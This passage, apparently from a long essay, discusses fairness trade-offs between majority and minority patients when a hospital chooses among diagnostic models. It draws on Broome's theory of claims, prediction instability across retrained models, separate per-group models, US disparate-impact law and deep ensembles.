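Broome's wider theory of fairness could offer a different reason for favouring B, because it concerns how people fare compared with each other. On this theory, fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. Castro explains in *Broomean(ish) Algorithmic Fairness?* that a claim is a reason, based on a duty to a person, for giving that person a good. If two patients have equal claims to a single kidney, only one can receive it, but a lottery that gives them equal chances goes some way towards treating them fairly.

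Sune Holm argues in *The Fairness in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) that several common fairness measures apply this theory. His running example is an algorithm that helps doctors decide which patients to refer to a specialist for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. Everyone who has the disease has an equal claim to a referral. If the algorithm misses the same share of cases in each group, then on Holm's reading all patients with the disease have the same chance of being referred.

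Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that equal rates across groups do not guarantee individuals equal chances. If a model always gives the same answer for the same data, each patient's chance of being missed is zero or one, while the group's rate is somewhere in between. The problem remains if the model's answers are partly random. Suppose a system gives a benefit to 20% of Black women, 80% of Black men, 80% of white women and 20% of white men, and the four groups are equally large. Men and women do equally well on average, and so do Black and white people, yet a Black woman has a quarter of a Black man's chance.

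Castro and Loi are right that Holm's argument depends on inferring individual chances from group rates, and that this inference fails. They do not conclude that group rates are irrelevant to fairness, and each has helped develop a replacement for the inference.

Castro proposes asking what caused an individual's result. A hospital lottery can be fair even if physics fixed its outcome in advance, as long as nobody lost for the wrong reason, such as not having friends at the hospital. In a simplified example, a law school admits applicants whose predicted first-year average is at least 3.7. A white man with a college average of 3.5 and an admission test score of 150 gets a prediction of 3.8. If he had been a Black woman with the same ability and diligence, racism and sexism would have lowered these figures to 3.0 and 145, and the prediction to 3.5. The system is unfair because it treats equally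 able and diligent people differently.

A gap in group rates can be evidence of such causes, but closing the gap does not remove them. The surgical patients might also have a complaint under Castro's proposal, which is based on how easily an error could have been avoided. If two admissions systems are equally accurate for each group, Castro prefers one that errs because an applicant had a bad day in the exam to one that errs because of the applicant's parents' education, since the first kind of mistake could easily have been avoided. In medicine, though, the causal question can be very hard to answer. To test A this way, the hospital would need to know what a minority patient's scan would have looked like had the patient belonged to the majority.

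The other replacement keeps the group rates. *The Representative Individuals Approach to Fair Machine Learning*, also by Castro and Loi, treats them as the chances of an imaginary person who represents a social role. On this account, we owe it to real people to ensure that their representative has an appropriate chance. This gives the group rates a meaning, but a patient whom A misdiagnoses at every visit could reasonably ask why an imaginary person's 75% chance should comfort them.

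Even if rates could be linked to chances, fairness would not be the only consideration. Christian Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly* that withholding a good from everyone satisfies Broome's principle, since it treats equal claims equally. D would then be perfectly fair to the two groups. Wintein and Heilmann try to avoid this result by saying that fairness also requires satisfying claims as far as possible, and that this requirement takes priority over proportionality.

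Some philosophers would use lotteries to give people fair chances. Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, uses Broome's theory to argue that fixed decision thresholds are sometimes unfair. *Fair by chance?* (2026) argues that when a costly treatment, such as immunotherapy, works for relatively few patients, each patient's chance of getting it should match their predicted chance of responding. This lowers the success rate. If one course of treatment is available for two patients with 80% and 20% chances of responding, always treating the first succeeds 80% of the time, while a lottery with those odds succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

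A lottery makes more sense for a scarce treatment than for a diagnosis, which the hospital can give to everyone. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2023) examines a method that equalises error rates by deciding some cases in the better-served group at random. Two identical patients can then get different answers, and in the extreme case the method ignores everything about a patient except their group. The hospital equalises the group rates by discarding information that would have helped particular people.

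### Patients whose diagnosis changes with the model

The 180 extra errors in the majority and the 100 fewer in the minority are net figures, so the number of patients whose diagnoses change could be much larger. B might correct 120 majority errors and make 300 new ones, and correct 130 minority errors and make 30 new ones. Then 330 patients, including 30 from the minority, would lose a correct diagnosis, and 250, including 130 from the minority, would gain one.

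A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) notes that these flips can occur even in cases that the old model classified with high confidence. For models that have to learn additional categories, the paper proposes preserving the margins by which the old model separated its existing categories, but this can make the new model less accurate on the added ones. Protecting everyone who already has a correct answer may therefore mean worse results for people whom the old model never served.

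Diagnoses can change even when nobody is trying to improve the model. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and network design, they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the final layer. In the main experiments, statistical tests found no significant difference in accuracy between models in the same set, except for two models for abdominal scans. Yet the models in one set gave conflicting predictions for half the breast ultrasound images, and those in another did so for 1.2% of the blood cell images. These figures count an image if even one of the 50 models differs from the rest, so two models picked at random would conflict less often.

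Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a smaller network with a larger one. On chest X-rays, average accuracy barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but the level of agreement among the 50 models changed for 13.4% of the images. For 5.2%, the change was between complete agreement and some disagreement. These figures measure how stable a diagnosis is, not how many diagnoses the larger network reversed.

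They cite a mathematical result that gives a rough estimate of the number of reversals. Under certain conditions, two models trained from different random starts disagree about as often as each one errs. If this held for A, which errs on 700 of the 10,000 patients, two versions of A would disagree about roughly 700 patients. Since there are only two possible diagnoses, one version must be right whenever they disagree. Replacing one version with the other would therefore take a correct diagnosis away from about 350 patients and give one to about 350 others, without changing the total number of errors.

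Other medical studies have found similar instability. *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* describes models for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, that performed similarly overall but whose predictions for individuals varied widely. However, a change in a patient's predicted risk often doesn't change the decision. In *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, many models predicted very different risks but generally classified more than 70% of patients the same way.

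Fairness methods also reverse some predictions. One method tested in *Fairness Theatre* (2026) gives each prediction a "bias score" and flips some of those with high scores, as long as overall accuracy stays above a minimum. With many other methods, it is harder to tell whose result will change.

Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023), in *When mitigating bias is unfair*, compared methods that reached similar accuracy and fairness on five tabular datasets. On each dataset, fewer than 9% of the people whose prediction changed under at least one method had it changed under every method. This is a strict measure, because a person isn't counted in that share if even one method leaves their prediction alone. But they also found large differences when they ran the same method ten times. On records of criminal defendants, one method changed 16.5% of predictions in an average run, but only 1.5% of predictions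 changed in every one of the ten runs. Another method, with no randomness, changed the same 13.6% every time.

A patient who loses a correct diagnosis when the hospital switches from model A to model B might also have lost it if the hospital had retrained A. Few people would call routine retraining unjust for that reason, provided that the new version is as accurate as the old one and its errors don't keep falling on the same people. A majority patient who objects to B therefore needs a stronger complaint than that A would have diagnosed them correctly.

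## What members of the majority could object to

Majority patients could make three stronger complaints about model B. The first is that the hospital might have been able to help the minority without making the majority's diagnoses less accurate. The second is that B might leave them with less than the hospital owes them. The third is that they should not have to accept less accurate diagnoses to close a gap they did nothing to cause.

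### How much of the loss the hospital could avoid

If E is available, the hospital cannot fully answer the first complaint, because E prevents 50 minority errors without making diagnosis worse for the majority. To justify B, the hospital then has to weigh an error in a minority patient more than 3.6 times as heavily as an error in a majority patient, instead of 1.8 times.

But E costs more than A. Suppose the difference is $200,000 for 10,000 patients, or $4,000 for each error E prevents. If the hospital could prevent more misdiagnoses by spending that money on nurses or scanners, buying E would also leave some patients without a correct diagnosis, though different ones. Majority patients can fairly ask the hospital to look for something like E, such as better equipment, more data or an ensemble of models, but they cannot ask it to pay whatever it costs.

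More data from minority patients does not always help, though it is the obvious thing to buy. In the X-ray collections described earlier, the error rate for patients under 40 was no lower where they made up a larger share of the images. Collecting data can also have hidden costs. A lender finds out whether people repay only by lending to them, so to learn about applicants it would normally refuse, it has to make loans that may not be repaid.

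Majority patients might also worry that collecting extra data from the minority already favours it. Fallah and colleagues show that it need not. A group's weight expresses how much its errors matter, while its share of the sample determines how much the developer learns about it, and the two can differ. For linear models, they derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of cases between two groups:

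majority cases / minority cases = (w₁σ₁ / w₂σ₂) × √(s₁/s₂)

Here w is a group's weight, σ measures how noisy its outcomes are, and s measures how widely its members' features vary, adjusted for how relevant they are to the shared model. The rule assumes that every case costs the same and that the developer already knows how the features vary in each group. If the developer has to learn this from the same sample, and the best models for the two groups are very different, the number of cases from each group should be closer to equal.

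Suppose s is the same for both groups, the majority has weight 0.9, and the minority's outcomes are three times as noisy. The ratio is then 3 to 1, so the minority should supply a quarter of the cases although it has only a tenth of the weight. Majority patients can gain from those cases too, because both groups use the same model.

The developer must keep each group's weight in training separate from its share of the sample. Ordinary training on this sample would give the minority a quarter of the total weight, which is more than the sixth at which B replaces A. Majority patients would then lose 2 points of accuracy through an oversight. To avoid this, the developer should calculate the average loss for each group separately, then weight the majority's average by 0.9 and the minority's by 0.1 and add them.

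More cases of the same kind bring a model closer to the Pareto frontier but do not move the frontier, so a transfer may remain however much data the hospital collects. Fallah and colleagues prove an upper limit on a model's distance from its target on the frontier, and this limit roughly halves when both samples quadruple. They also show that an estimation error with little overall effect can noticeably help one group and harm the other. A small sample could therefore cause part of the majority's loss under B.

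### Separate models and partial use

A hospital that already has both A and B could avoid the whole loss by using A for majority patients and B for minority patients. Accuracy would be 95% for the majority and 85% for the minority, with 600 errors in total, fewer than any of the five models makes alone.

In *Fairness without Harm*, Ustun, Liu and Parkes (2019) recommend training a separate model for each group in fields such as medicine, where using traits like sex or ethnicity can be acceptable. In their example, one group has 604 people and the other 600, and the same features predict opposite outcomes in the two groups. A shared model trained in the ordinary way fits the slightly larger group, so it is wrong for 33% of that group and 67% of the other. Requiring equal accuracy makes it wrong for 50% of each. Separate models are wrong for only 33% of each, so the larger group loses no accuracy.

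Adding group membership to a shared model's inputs is not always enough. Ustun and colleagues give a case where a feature predicts one outcome in one group and the opposite in the other. A simple linear model cannot represent this even with group membership as an input, but a separate linear model for each group can predict every case correctly.

"Fairness without Harm" sets two conditions for accepting a set of separate models. The first, rationality, is that each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as the shared model. The second, envy-freeness, is that each group's model is at least as accurate for that group as any other group's model. Using model A for the majority and model B for the minority meets both conditions.

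Their method splits people by attributes such as age and sex, trains a model for each branch, and uses held-out data to discard any set of models that appears to break either condition. They tested it on five datasets, two on reoffending and one each on income, sleep apnoea and lung cancer. In the main version, tests on new data found no violations, and the largest gain for any group ranged from 2.2 to 30.8 percentage points across the datasets. When they gave every subgroup its own logistic regression model, they found five violations. The tests count a violation only when the evidence is fairly strong, so they could miss a loss of accuracy in a small group. The accuracy gap also widened in two datasets, because some groups gained more than others.

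Separate models can harm a group that has too few cases to train one. In *Decoupled classifiers for fair and efficient machine learning* (2017), Dwork, Immorlica and colleagues propose transfer learning, which uses what a model learns from other groups. Ustun and colleagues point out that this can still leave some groups worse off. To use separate models, the hospital would also have to know each patient's group. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) proposes a method that doesn't use that information and tries to avoid harming any group.

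In the United States, the law makes it difficult to use separate models in lending, and Fallah and colleagues note that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also discourages them in hiring. Some patients may also dislike having a hospital choose their model by race. But where separate models are legal and patients accept them, the majority has a very strong objection to B, because the hospital could give minority patients the same accuracy without lowering the majority's.

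The hospital could also use A only for majority patients and have its doctors diagnose the minority. If the doctors are right for 85% of minority patients, the result is as good as combining A and B. If they are right for 80%, the total is 650 errors, the same as under E, and at 75% the result is no better than using A for everyone. The doctors would have to find time for 1,000 more diagnoses, and minority patients might wait longer for theirs.

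### The legal search for a less discriminatory alternative

US discrimination law also asks whether an alternative was available, though usually on behalf of the group that does worse. A disparate-impact case concerns a practice that looks neutral but affects groups differently. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes the three steps that courts generally follow, using employment as the example:

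1. The plaintiff shows that the practice leads to systematically different outcomes for a protected group.
2. The employer can answer that the practice serves an important and legitimate business goal.
3. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, which would serve the same goal without undue hardship and with less disparate impact.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines such an alternative mathematically. The alternative must be at least as accurate for both groups and at least as fair, and strictly better in at least one of these respects. E is a less discriminatory alternative to A, but B is not, because it is less accurate than A for the majority. Under this definition, the search can uncover avoidable disparities but never requires a transfer.

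Using A for the majority and B for the minority makes 180 fewer errors in the majority than using B for everyone, and no more in the minority. Yet if fairness means a small accuracy gap, the definition oddly does not count this combination as a less discriminatory alternative to B, because the gap grows from 8 points to 10. A majority patient who objects to B needs the simpler test of whether another option would serve one group better and the other no worse.

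Developers can sometimes find an alternative just by retraining, because models that differ only in their random starting values can be similarly accurate but affect groups differently. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) offers a rule for when to stop looking. As the developer retrains, they calculate an upper limit on how far the disparity is likely to fall with further retraining. A company could show this limit to a court, but it covers only retraining of the same kind. New data or a different type of model might do better.

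Wilms and Heitz propose a limit that does not depend on the type of model. To calculate it, a developer needs only good estimates of how the probability of the relevant outcome varies within each group. But the limit allows rules that use group membership, so a lender that cannot legally use such rules may be unable to reach it.

The law is changing. According to ABA Banking Journal, President Trump issued executive orders in 2025 telling federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules. In April 2026 the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, finalised changes, effective July 21, to the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under the old version, a practice with unequal effects could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need and no less unequal practice could reasonably meet that need as well. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule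 Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* explains that the regulator has now concluded that the act does not allow disparate-impact claims.

Two lawsuits challenge the change. Fair housing groups filed the first in Washington in May (National Law Review, *Fair Housing Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Rollback*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second in October (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). The new rule remains in force. The two sides will not finish their written arguments in the first case until January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

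Other federal agencies are also retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*), and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has proposed rescinding its hiring guidelines (Law360, *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*). But Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advised lenders in spring 2026 that they could still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws. Fourteen state attorneys general said in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

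Opponents of disparate-impact rules object for a different reason than the majority patients do. The Federal Trade Commission argues that the rules effectively make companies take race into account. The Mortgage Bankers Association argues much the same in a suit against a new rule in New Jersey (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). An alternative that is at least as accurate for everyone would answer an objection about lost accuracy but not this one, because a lender might still choose it for its effect on racial groups.

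### What the majority is owed

Majority patients could object that B lowers their accuracy by 2 points, but this is a loss only relative to A. A is special only in that training produces it when every error counts equally. If the hospital had been using B, minority patients could object that switching to A would lower their accuracy by 10 points. Treating the existing model as the baseline therefore protects whichever group that model favours. Patients and doctors may have come to rely on A, which is a reason to warn them and change gradually, but their reliance does not give them a permanent right to it.

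A more natural baseline is the diagnoses patients would get without any model. Suppose the hospital's doctors are right for 85% of majority patients and 80% of minority patients. B improves diagnosis for both groups, while A makes it worse for the minority. The majority gains less from B than it would from A, but it still gains. If the doctors were right for 94% of majority patients, B would leave the majority worse off than having no model, and its members would have a much stronger complaint.

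A third possible baseline is the best model the hospital could build for each group alone. Suppose these models would be right for 95% of the majority and 88% of the minority. A group's regret is the accuracy it loses by sharing a model instead of using its own best one. The larger of the two groups' regrets is 13 points under A, 9 under C and 3 under B, so a rule that minimises the larger regret selects B. A group can claim that it is owed its own best model only if the hospital could provide separate models.

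*Maximin Relative Improvement* uses both a starting point and each group's best model. A group's score is

relative improvement = (baseline risk − risk under the model) / (baseline risk − risk under the group's best model).

A score of 100% means that the shared model is as good for the group as its own best model. Zero means that it is no better than the baseline, and a negative score means that it is worse. The rule picks the model whose lowest group score is highest. If the baseline is guessing, with 50% accuracy, the hospital's models compare as follows (majority/minority):

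| Model | Gain over guessing (points) | Regret (points) | Relative improvement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45/25 | 0/13 | 100/66 |
| B | 43/35 | 2/3 | 96/92 |
| C | 36/36 | 9/2 | 80/95 |
| E | 45/30 | 0/8 | 100/79 |

B has the highest minimum score, at 92%, higher even than E's. C would win if the rule compared gains in points, because the smaller of its two gains is one point larger than the smaller of B's. But C gives the majority only 80% of what it could have gained from its own best model, while the minority gets 95% of what it could have gained from its own.

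### Groups as bargainers

The paper justifies its rule by treating the groups as if they were negotiating over a shared model. Each wants its own best model, and both get the baseline if they cannot agree. When there are two groups and the possible risks have a suitable mathematical shape, the rule gives the bargaining solution that Kalai and Smorodinsky published in 1975. No other solution satisfies all four of these conditions:

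- No available model is better for one group and at least as good for the other.
- Swapping the groups' names makes no difference.
- Changing the units or starting point of a group's losses makes no difference.
- If more models become available but the other group's best possible result stays the same, a group never ends up worse off.

With more than two groups, no solution satisfies all four conditions, so the paper weakens the last one and breaks ties by leximin. The rule also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline, as long as the baseline is an available model. The baseline scores zero for every group, so the model with the highest minimum must score at least zero for each.

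Minimising the largest regret has no such guarantee. The paper tests both rules on 2018 census data from North Dakota, predicting workers' incomes from their age alone. Compared with a baseline of predicting the average income for everyone, using age could improve predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimising the largest regret gave relative improvements of −74% for white workers and 82% for non-white workers, so the predictions for white workers were worse than the baseline. The relative improvement rule gave 57% for each group.

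This happens because regret measures each group's shortfall in absolute units. If white workers could gain at most 1 unit, non-white workers could gain at most about 10. White workers at −74% then fall 1.74 units short of their best result and non-white workers at 82% fall 1.8 units short, so their regrets are nearly equal. White workers have good reason to object to predictions worse than a simple average.

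But moving to 57% for both also has a drawback, since it worsens predictions by about 2.5 units for the average non-white worker and improves them by only about 1.3 for the average white worker. The condition about units obscures this difference because it treats the groups' losses as impossible to compare. That may be reasonable for income predictions, but it is harder to defend in the hospital, where a misdiagnosis can be equally bad for patients in either group.

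Minimising regret does not always work against the majority or against white people. In Hawaii, where age predicts income much better for white workers, minimising regret gave white workers 78% and non-white workers 24%. The researchers compared groups by sex and by race in all 50 states, using each of four features on its own. In 26% of these comparisons, one group could gain more than twice as much as the other, so the choice between the rules will often matter.

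The baseline matters at least as much as the rule. The paper advises against using a shared model such as A, because a group that is already satisfied has no reason to bargain. In the hospital, the formula would also require dividing by zero, because the majority's accuracy under A is already as high as under its own best model. Ustun and colleagues use the shared model as their baseline, but they are asking whether separate models would improve on it.

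Other baselines can reverse the result. If doctors are right for 92% of majority patients and 75% of minority patients, B scores 33 for the majority and 77 for the minority, while E scores 100 and 38, so E wins. For classification, the paper suggests a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. If only a tenth of patients have the disease, declaring everyone healthy is right 90% of the time, which is more often than the best model for the minority. The formula then doesn't work, because it assumes that every group can improve on the baseline.

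The rule also does not depend on group size, so it would still rank B above A if there were 900,000 majority patients. Majority patients could accept every condition about efficiency and still reject the one about swapping names, arguing that a group of 900,000 people is not in the same position as a group of 1,000.

### Gaps the majority did not cause

Neither majority nor minority patients chose the training data. Someone has to bear the errors of a shared model, and each minority patient bears far more of the risk under A. Majority patients could object that they did nothing wrong. That would be a strong objection to B if B were a punishment, but it is much weaker when the hospital is dividing errors among people who are all innocent.

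The cause of the gap can still affect how much of it majority patients should help to close. If each group had its own best model, with accuracies of 95% for the majority and 88% for the minority, 7 of the 20 points of the gap under A would remain, because minority cases are harder to predict with the data available. Minority patients lose the other 13 points because the shared model suits them badly. B recovers 10 of those 13 points and lowers the majority's accuracy by 2. C recovers just one more, and closes the rest of the gap by lowering the majority's accuracy by another 7 points. Majority patients can reasonably object that they did not make minority cases harder to predict, and that most of their extra loss under C only equalizes accuracy without making those cases easier to predict.

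Minority cases might be harder to predict because nobody has developed a good test for the form of the disease that minority patients tend to have. A better test could then raise accuracy for these patients above 88%, and the hospital or the developer might be to blame for not looking for one.

If the hospital neglected to collect minority data, it should pay to collect it now. Majority patients can fairly object if it uses B indefinitely to avoid that expense. But collecting the data may take a year, and the hospital has to use some model in the meantime. Its negligence is no reason to leave all the resulting errors with minority patients, who are also its victims.

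Neglect of the minority can also lower the baseline for measuring the majority's loss. Suppose the hospital spent most of its data budget on clinics that mainly serve the majority, and that a fair division would have produced a model with 94% accuracy for the majority and 82% for the minority. One of the majority's 95 points then came from money that the hospital should have spent on the minority. Compared with the fair division, majority patients lose only 1 point under B.

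Past injustice is harder to assess. If minority patients have few records because other institutions long refused to treat them, some majority patients may have benefited from that refusal, perhaps through better care or a more accurate model. But B's 180 extra errors are as likely to fall on a majority patient who recently arrived in the country, or who was too poor to see a doctor, as on one whose family has had good care for generations. Past injustice is therefore a better argument for making governments or hospitals pay for data than for deciding which patients a model should misdiagnose. It supports B more directly if minority patients are still worse off, since an error may then do them more harm.

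We can test whether the cause matters in itself by comparing two hospitals with the same models and kinds of patients. At one, managers decided not to keep minority patients' scans, and at the other, a fire destroyed them. At both hospitals, a minority patient faces a 25% risk of misdiagnosis under A, and a majority patient would lose 2 points under B. It is hard to believe that B could be right in one hospital and wrong in the other. But the first hospital owes its minority patients an apology, and it should be willing to spend more on new data than the second.

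### Doing harm and withholding a benefit

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to prevent an equal harm. A majority patient could therefore argue that B harms the majority, while A merely fails to help the minority. If this argument is right, the hospital would need a much stronger case for B than if only the error counts mattered.

But the hospital also acts when it uses A. Suppose again that its doctors are right for 80% of minority patients. A is right for only 75% of them, so the hospital makes them worse off by using it and stops doing so if it switches to B. Majority patients who object would be asking the hospital to keep harming other people so that they can keep a benefit. If the doctors are less accurate than A for both groups, A harms neither group overall, and choosing B withholds part of a possible benefit from majority patients.

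B also doesn't use the majority's errors as a means of helping the minority. If the hospital found a way to correct all 180 of them, minority patients would be just as well off. The errors are a side effect of fitting one model to two groups. With D, the extra errors themselves close the gap, so a majority patient could fairly complain that the hospital was misdiagnosing people to improve a statistic.

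The kind of error matters too, because a hospital that misses a disease fails to prevent harm, while one that performs an unnecessary operation after a false alarm causes the harm itself. The earlier version B1, for example, gives the majority 180 more false alarms. It gives the minority 80 fewer false alarms and 20 fewer missed diseases, where each missed disease is as bad as ten false alarms.

Now suppose that harm the hospital does counts *k* times as much as equal harm it fails to prevent. The majority's loss becomes 180*k* and the minority's gain becomes 80*k* + 200, so B is better than A only if *k* is below 2. Someone who thinks that doing harm is more than twice as bad as failing to prevent it would reject this version of B, even though it lowers total harm. The hospital could partly answer this objection by requiring a second test before any operation. Most false alarms would then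 lead only to an extra test and some worry, so a smaller benefit to the minority would be enough to justify them.

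## Ensembles and the price of fairer predictions

Majority patients' first complaint about model B was that the hospital might be able to help minority patients without making more errors on the majority. One simple way to try is to train several copies of the same model and combine their answers, which is called a deep ensemble when the copies are neural networks. An ordinary ensemble needs no information about groups and is not designed to make predictions fairer, but it can reduce errors in every group at once. The groups rarely gain equally, and sometimes the better-served group gains more.

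### How averaging removes errors

The networks in an ordinary ensemble have the same design and training data. They differ only because each starts with different random weights, trains on the images in a different order, and gets different random alterations of them, such as flips. The developer then averages the networks' predicted probabilities or takes a majority vote.

Suppose the hospital trains many versions of model A. Every version is right about the same 600 minority patients and wrong about the same 200. For each of the other 200 minority patients, each version has a 25% chance of being wrong, independently of the other versions. A single version therefore averages 200 + 50 = 250 errors, A's usual total. On the 200 patients whose diagnoses vary, a vote among three versions makes about 31 errors instead of 50, a vote among five about 21, and a vote among 21 about one. Voting doesn't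 help the 200 patients whom every version misdiagnoses. If all versions also make the same 450 errors on majority patients, the large ensemble has almost exactly the accuracy of model E, 95% for the majority and 80% for the minority.

Voting helps the unstable patients because most versions are right about each of them. If each version had a 60% chance of being wrong about a patient, a large ensemble would be wrong almost every time. *OxEnsemble* builds on a 2023 theorem by Theisen and colleagues that deals with this risk. They call an ensemble competent if, roughly, it is more likely to be confidently right than confidently wrong. A vote by a competent ensemble is at least as accurate as its average member. When there are two possible answers, the theorem also limits the gain:

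disagreement / error rate ≥ share of errors removed ≥ (disagreement / error rate) − 1

Disagreement is how often two members of an ensemble give different answers. The share of errors that a vote removes is never below zero. In the example, two versions of A disagree on 7.5% of minority patients, and each is wrong on 25% of them. A vote can therefore remove at most 30% of the minority's errors, and a large ensemble removes about 20%. The versions never disagree on majority patients, so a vote changes nothing for them.

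Averaging an ensemble's predictions often helps a poorly served group most, because that group has more errors to remove and the networks' predictions differ more on its cases. But a high error rate does not guarantee a large gain. If the same symptoms indicate different chances of disease in the two groups, every network will learn roughly the same compromise between them, and averaging will not change it. Averaging can bring a model closer to the Pareto frontier, but it does not change how much each group counts in training.

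Ensembles also make the remaining errors more persistent. A patient whom most versions of a model misdiagnose might get a correct diagnosis after the model is retrained, but a large ensemble will misdiagnose that patient almost every time.

### Large gains for the worst-served cases

Ko and colleagues reported in 2023 that ordinary ensembles can improve accuracy most for the groups where it is lowest. On the hair-colour task in CelebA, using an ensemble of 20 networks instead of a single network raised average accuracy from 92.02% to 94.04% and accuracy for blond men from 9.44% to 21.80%.

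The majority did not lose accuracy on average. Blond men are 6% of the blond people in the dataset and a smaller share of everyone in it, so their gain accounts for less than 0.8 points of the 2-point rise in average accuracy. The rest must have come from other people.

Even so, the ensemble misclassified nearly four in five blond men. On the same dataset, Sagawa and colleagues used group DRO, which trains for the worst-served group, and reached 88.9% accuracy in that group, while average accuracy fell by 2 points. The figures are not directly comparable, because Sagawa and colleagues used a different network and ordinary training worked much better for blond men in their study. But the results suggest that a method aimed at the worst-served group can help that group far more than averaging can, while somewhat lowering accuracy for others.

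Ko and colleagues also tested ensembles on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in many categories. They picked out the ten categories where a single network did best and the ten where it did worst. These are some of the results:

| Network design | Ten best categories, single/ensemble (%) | Ten worst categories, single/ensemble (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 82.8/86.7 | 15.2/23.6 |
| ResNet50 | 86.2/87.4 | 22.0/28.1 |
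| VGG16 | 89.2/90.3 | 26.2/38.7 |
| Vision transformer | 84.2/85.6 | 17.2/22.4 |

The worst categories gained more percentage points with every design. Ko and colleagues emphasise relative gains in accuracy, which make the difference look larger. With ResNet9, accuracy in the worst categories rose by 8.4 points from 15.2%, a relative gain of 55%. However, the ResNet9 ensemble removed a larger share of the errors in the best categories (22%) than in the worst (10%). Percentage points are the most useful of these measures for the hospital, because they show how many more people in every hundred get a correct answer.

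Part of the gain in the worst categories probably comes from how they were selected. Some were among the worst because that network happened to do badly on them, and a second network would probably have done better even without an ensemble. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing the worst categories on one set of images and measuring the gain on another. The CelebA result does not have this problem because the researchers defined the group in advance.

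On the photographs, average accuracy levelled off after four or five networks, but accuracy on the worst categories kept rising slowly in ensembles of up to 50. On deliberately corrupted images from CIFAR-100, the relative gain from ensembling rose from 20% at the mildest level of corruption to 40% at the most severe.

Disagreement between networks explains much of this pattern. For one network design, two networks disagreed on 8% of the images in the CIFAR-100 categories classified most accurately and 40% of those in the categories classified least accurately. Most of the differences between networks came from the order of the training images. In most combinations of dataset and design, varying only that order narrowed the gap between the best and worst categories more than varying every source of randomness did.

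### Gains for everyone that widen a gap

Ensembles can affect groups of people differently from categories of photographs. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 networks and combined them into ensembles of ten. They compared groups by age, gender or race in 15 tasks, using two collections of faces, FairFace and UTKFace, and the chest X-rays of CheXpert. Accuracy rose for both groups in every task.

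But some gaps grew. In one task, networks judged from a FairFace photograph whether a person was at least 40. The ensemble raised accuracy from 79.4% to 81.6%. It also widened the selection gap, the difference between men and women in how often the model gives the positive answer, by 2.2 points, from about 17 to over 19. The gap in recall grew by 1.7 points.

The ensemble gave fewer women a positive answer but found as many true cases among them as before, so the selection gap widened because women received fewer false positives. Among men, it found more true cases and made fewer false positives, which widened the recall gap but left the share with a positive answer about the same. The wider selection gap would matter where a false positive benefits the person, as a mistaken job offer might. The wider recall gap is more worrying in medicine, because it would mean that missed diseases had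 become rarer in only one group.

Ensembles do not always widen gaps. When the networks predicted gender in FairFace, using an ensemble narrowed the recall gap between younger and older people by 0.7 points. On the X-rays, the effects were generally smaller, though the recall gap by age grew by 0.8 points. Where an ensemble changed the gaps, the change was usually greater with larger networks.

Schweighofer and colleagues attribute these differences to predictive diversity, which measures how much the networks' probabilities for the right answer vary:

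diversity = log(average probability) − average of log(probability)

For example, suppose one network gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3. The logarithm of their average, 0.6, is about −0.51, while the average of their logarithms is about −0.65. Diversity is the difference between these two figures, 0.14. If both networks gave 0.6, diversity would be zero and averaging would change nothing. The researchers average diversity over all the cases in a group. They found that it differed greatly between groups in tasks where the ensemble changed the gaps between them, and only slightly in other tasks.

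They then tested the explanation by creating such a difference. Networks had to tell T-shirts from shirts using two pictures per example. In one group the two pictures were identical, and in the other they were different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could rely on either picture in the second group, so they varied more. The ensemble raised accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but the recall gap grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points. When they replaced the second picture with random noise in both groups, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points and the recall gap did not grow. This is good evidence that diversity can cause unequal gains, but the evidence for the real faces and X-rays is only a correlation.

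In this experiment the group with more useful information gained the most, but Ko and colleagues found the most disagreement in the worst-performing categories. A developer therefore cannot assume that an ensemble will favour the worse-served group, and has to measure disagreement for each group separately.

### Correcting the gap with thresholds

An ensemble's gap between groups is often easy to reduce after training. Schweighofer and colleagues used a method that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016, which gives each group its own threshold for a positive answer. It works well with ensembles because their probabilities match actual frequencies more closely than those of single networks. The best threshold for each group was clear and stable with an ensemble, whereas with a single network any threshold between 0.2 and 0.8 gave similar accuracy and the best one varied from run to run.

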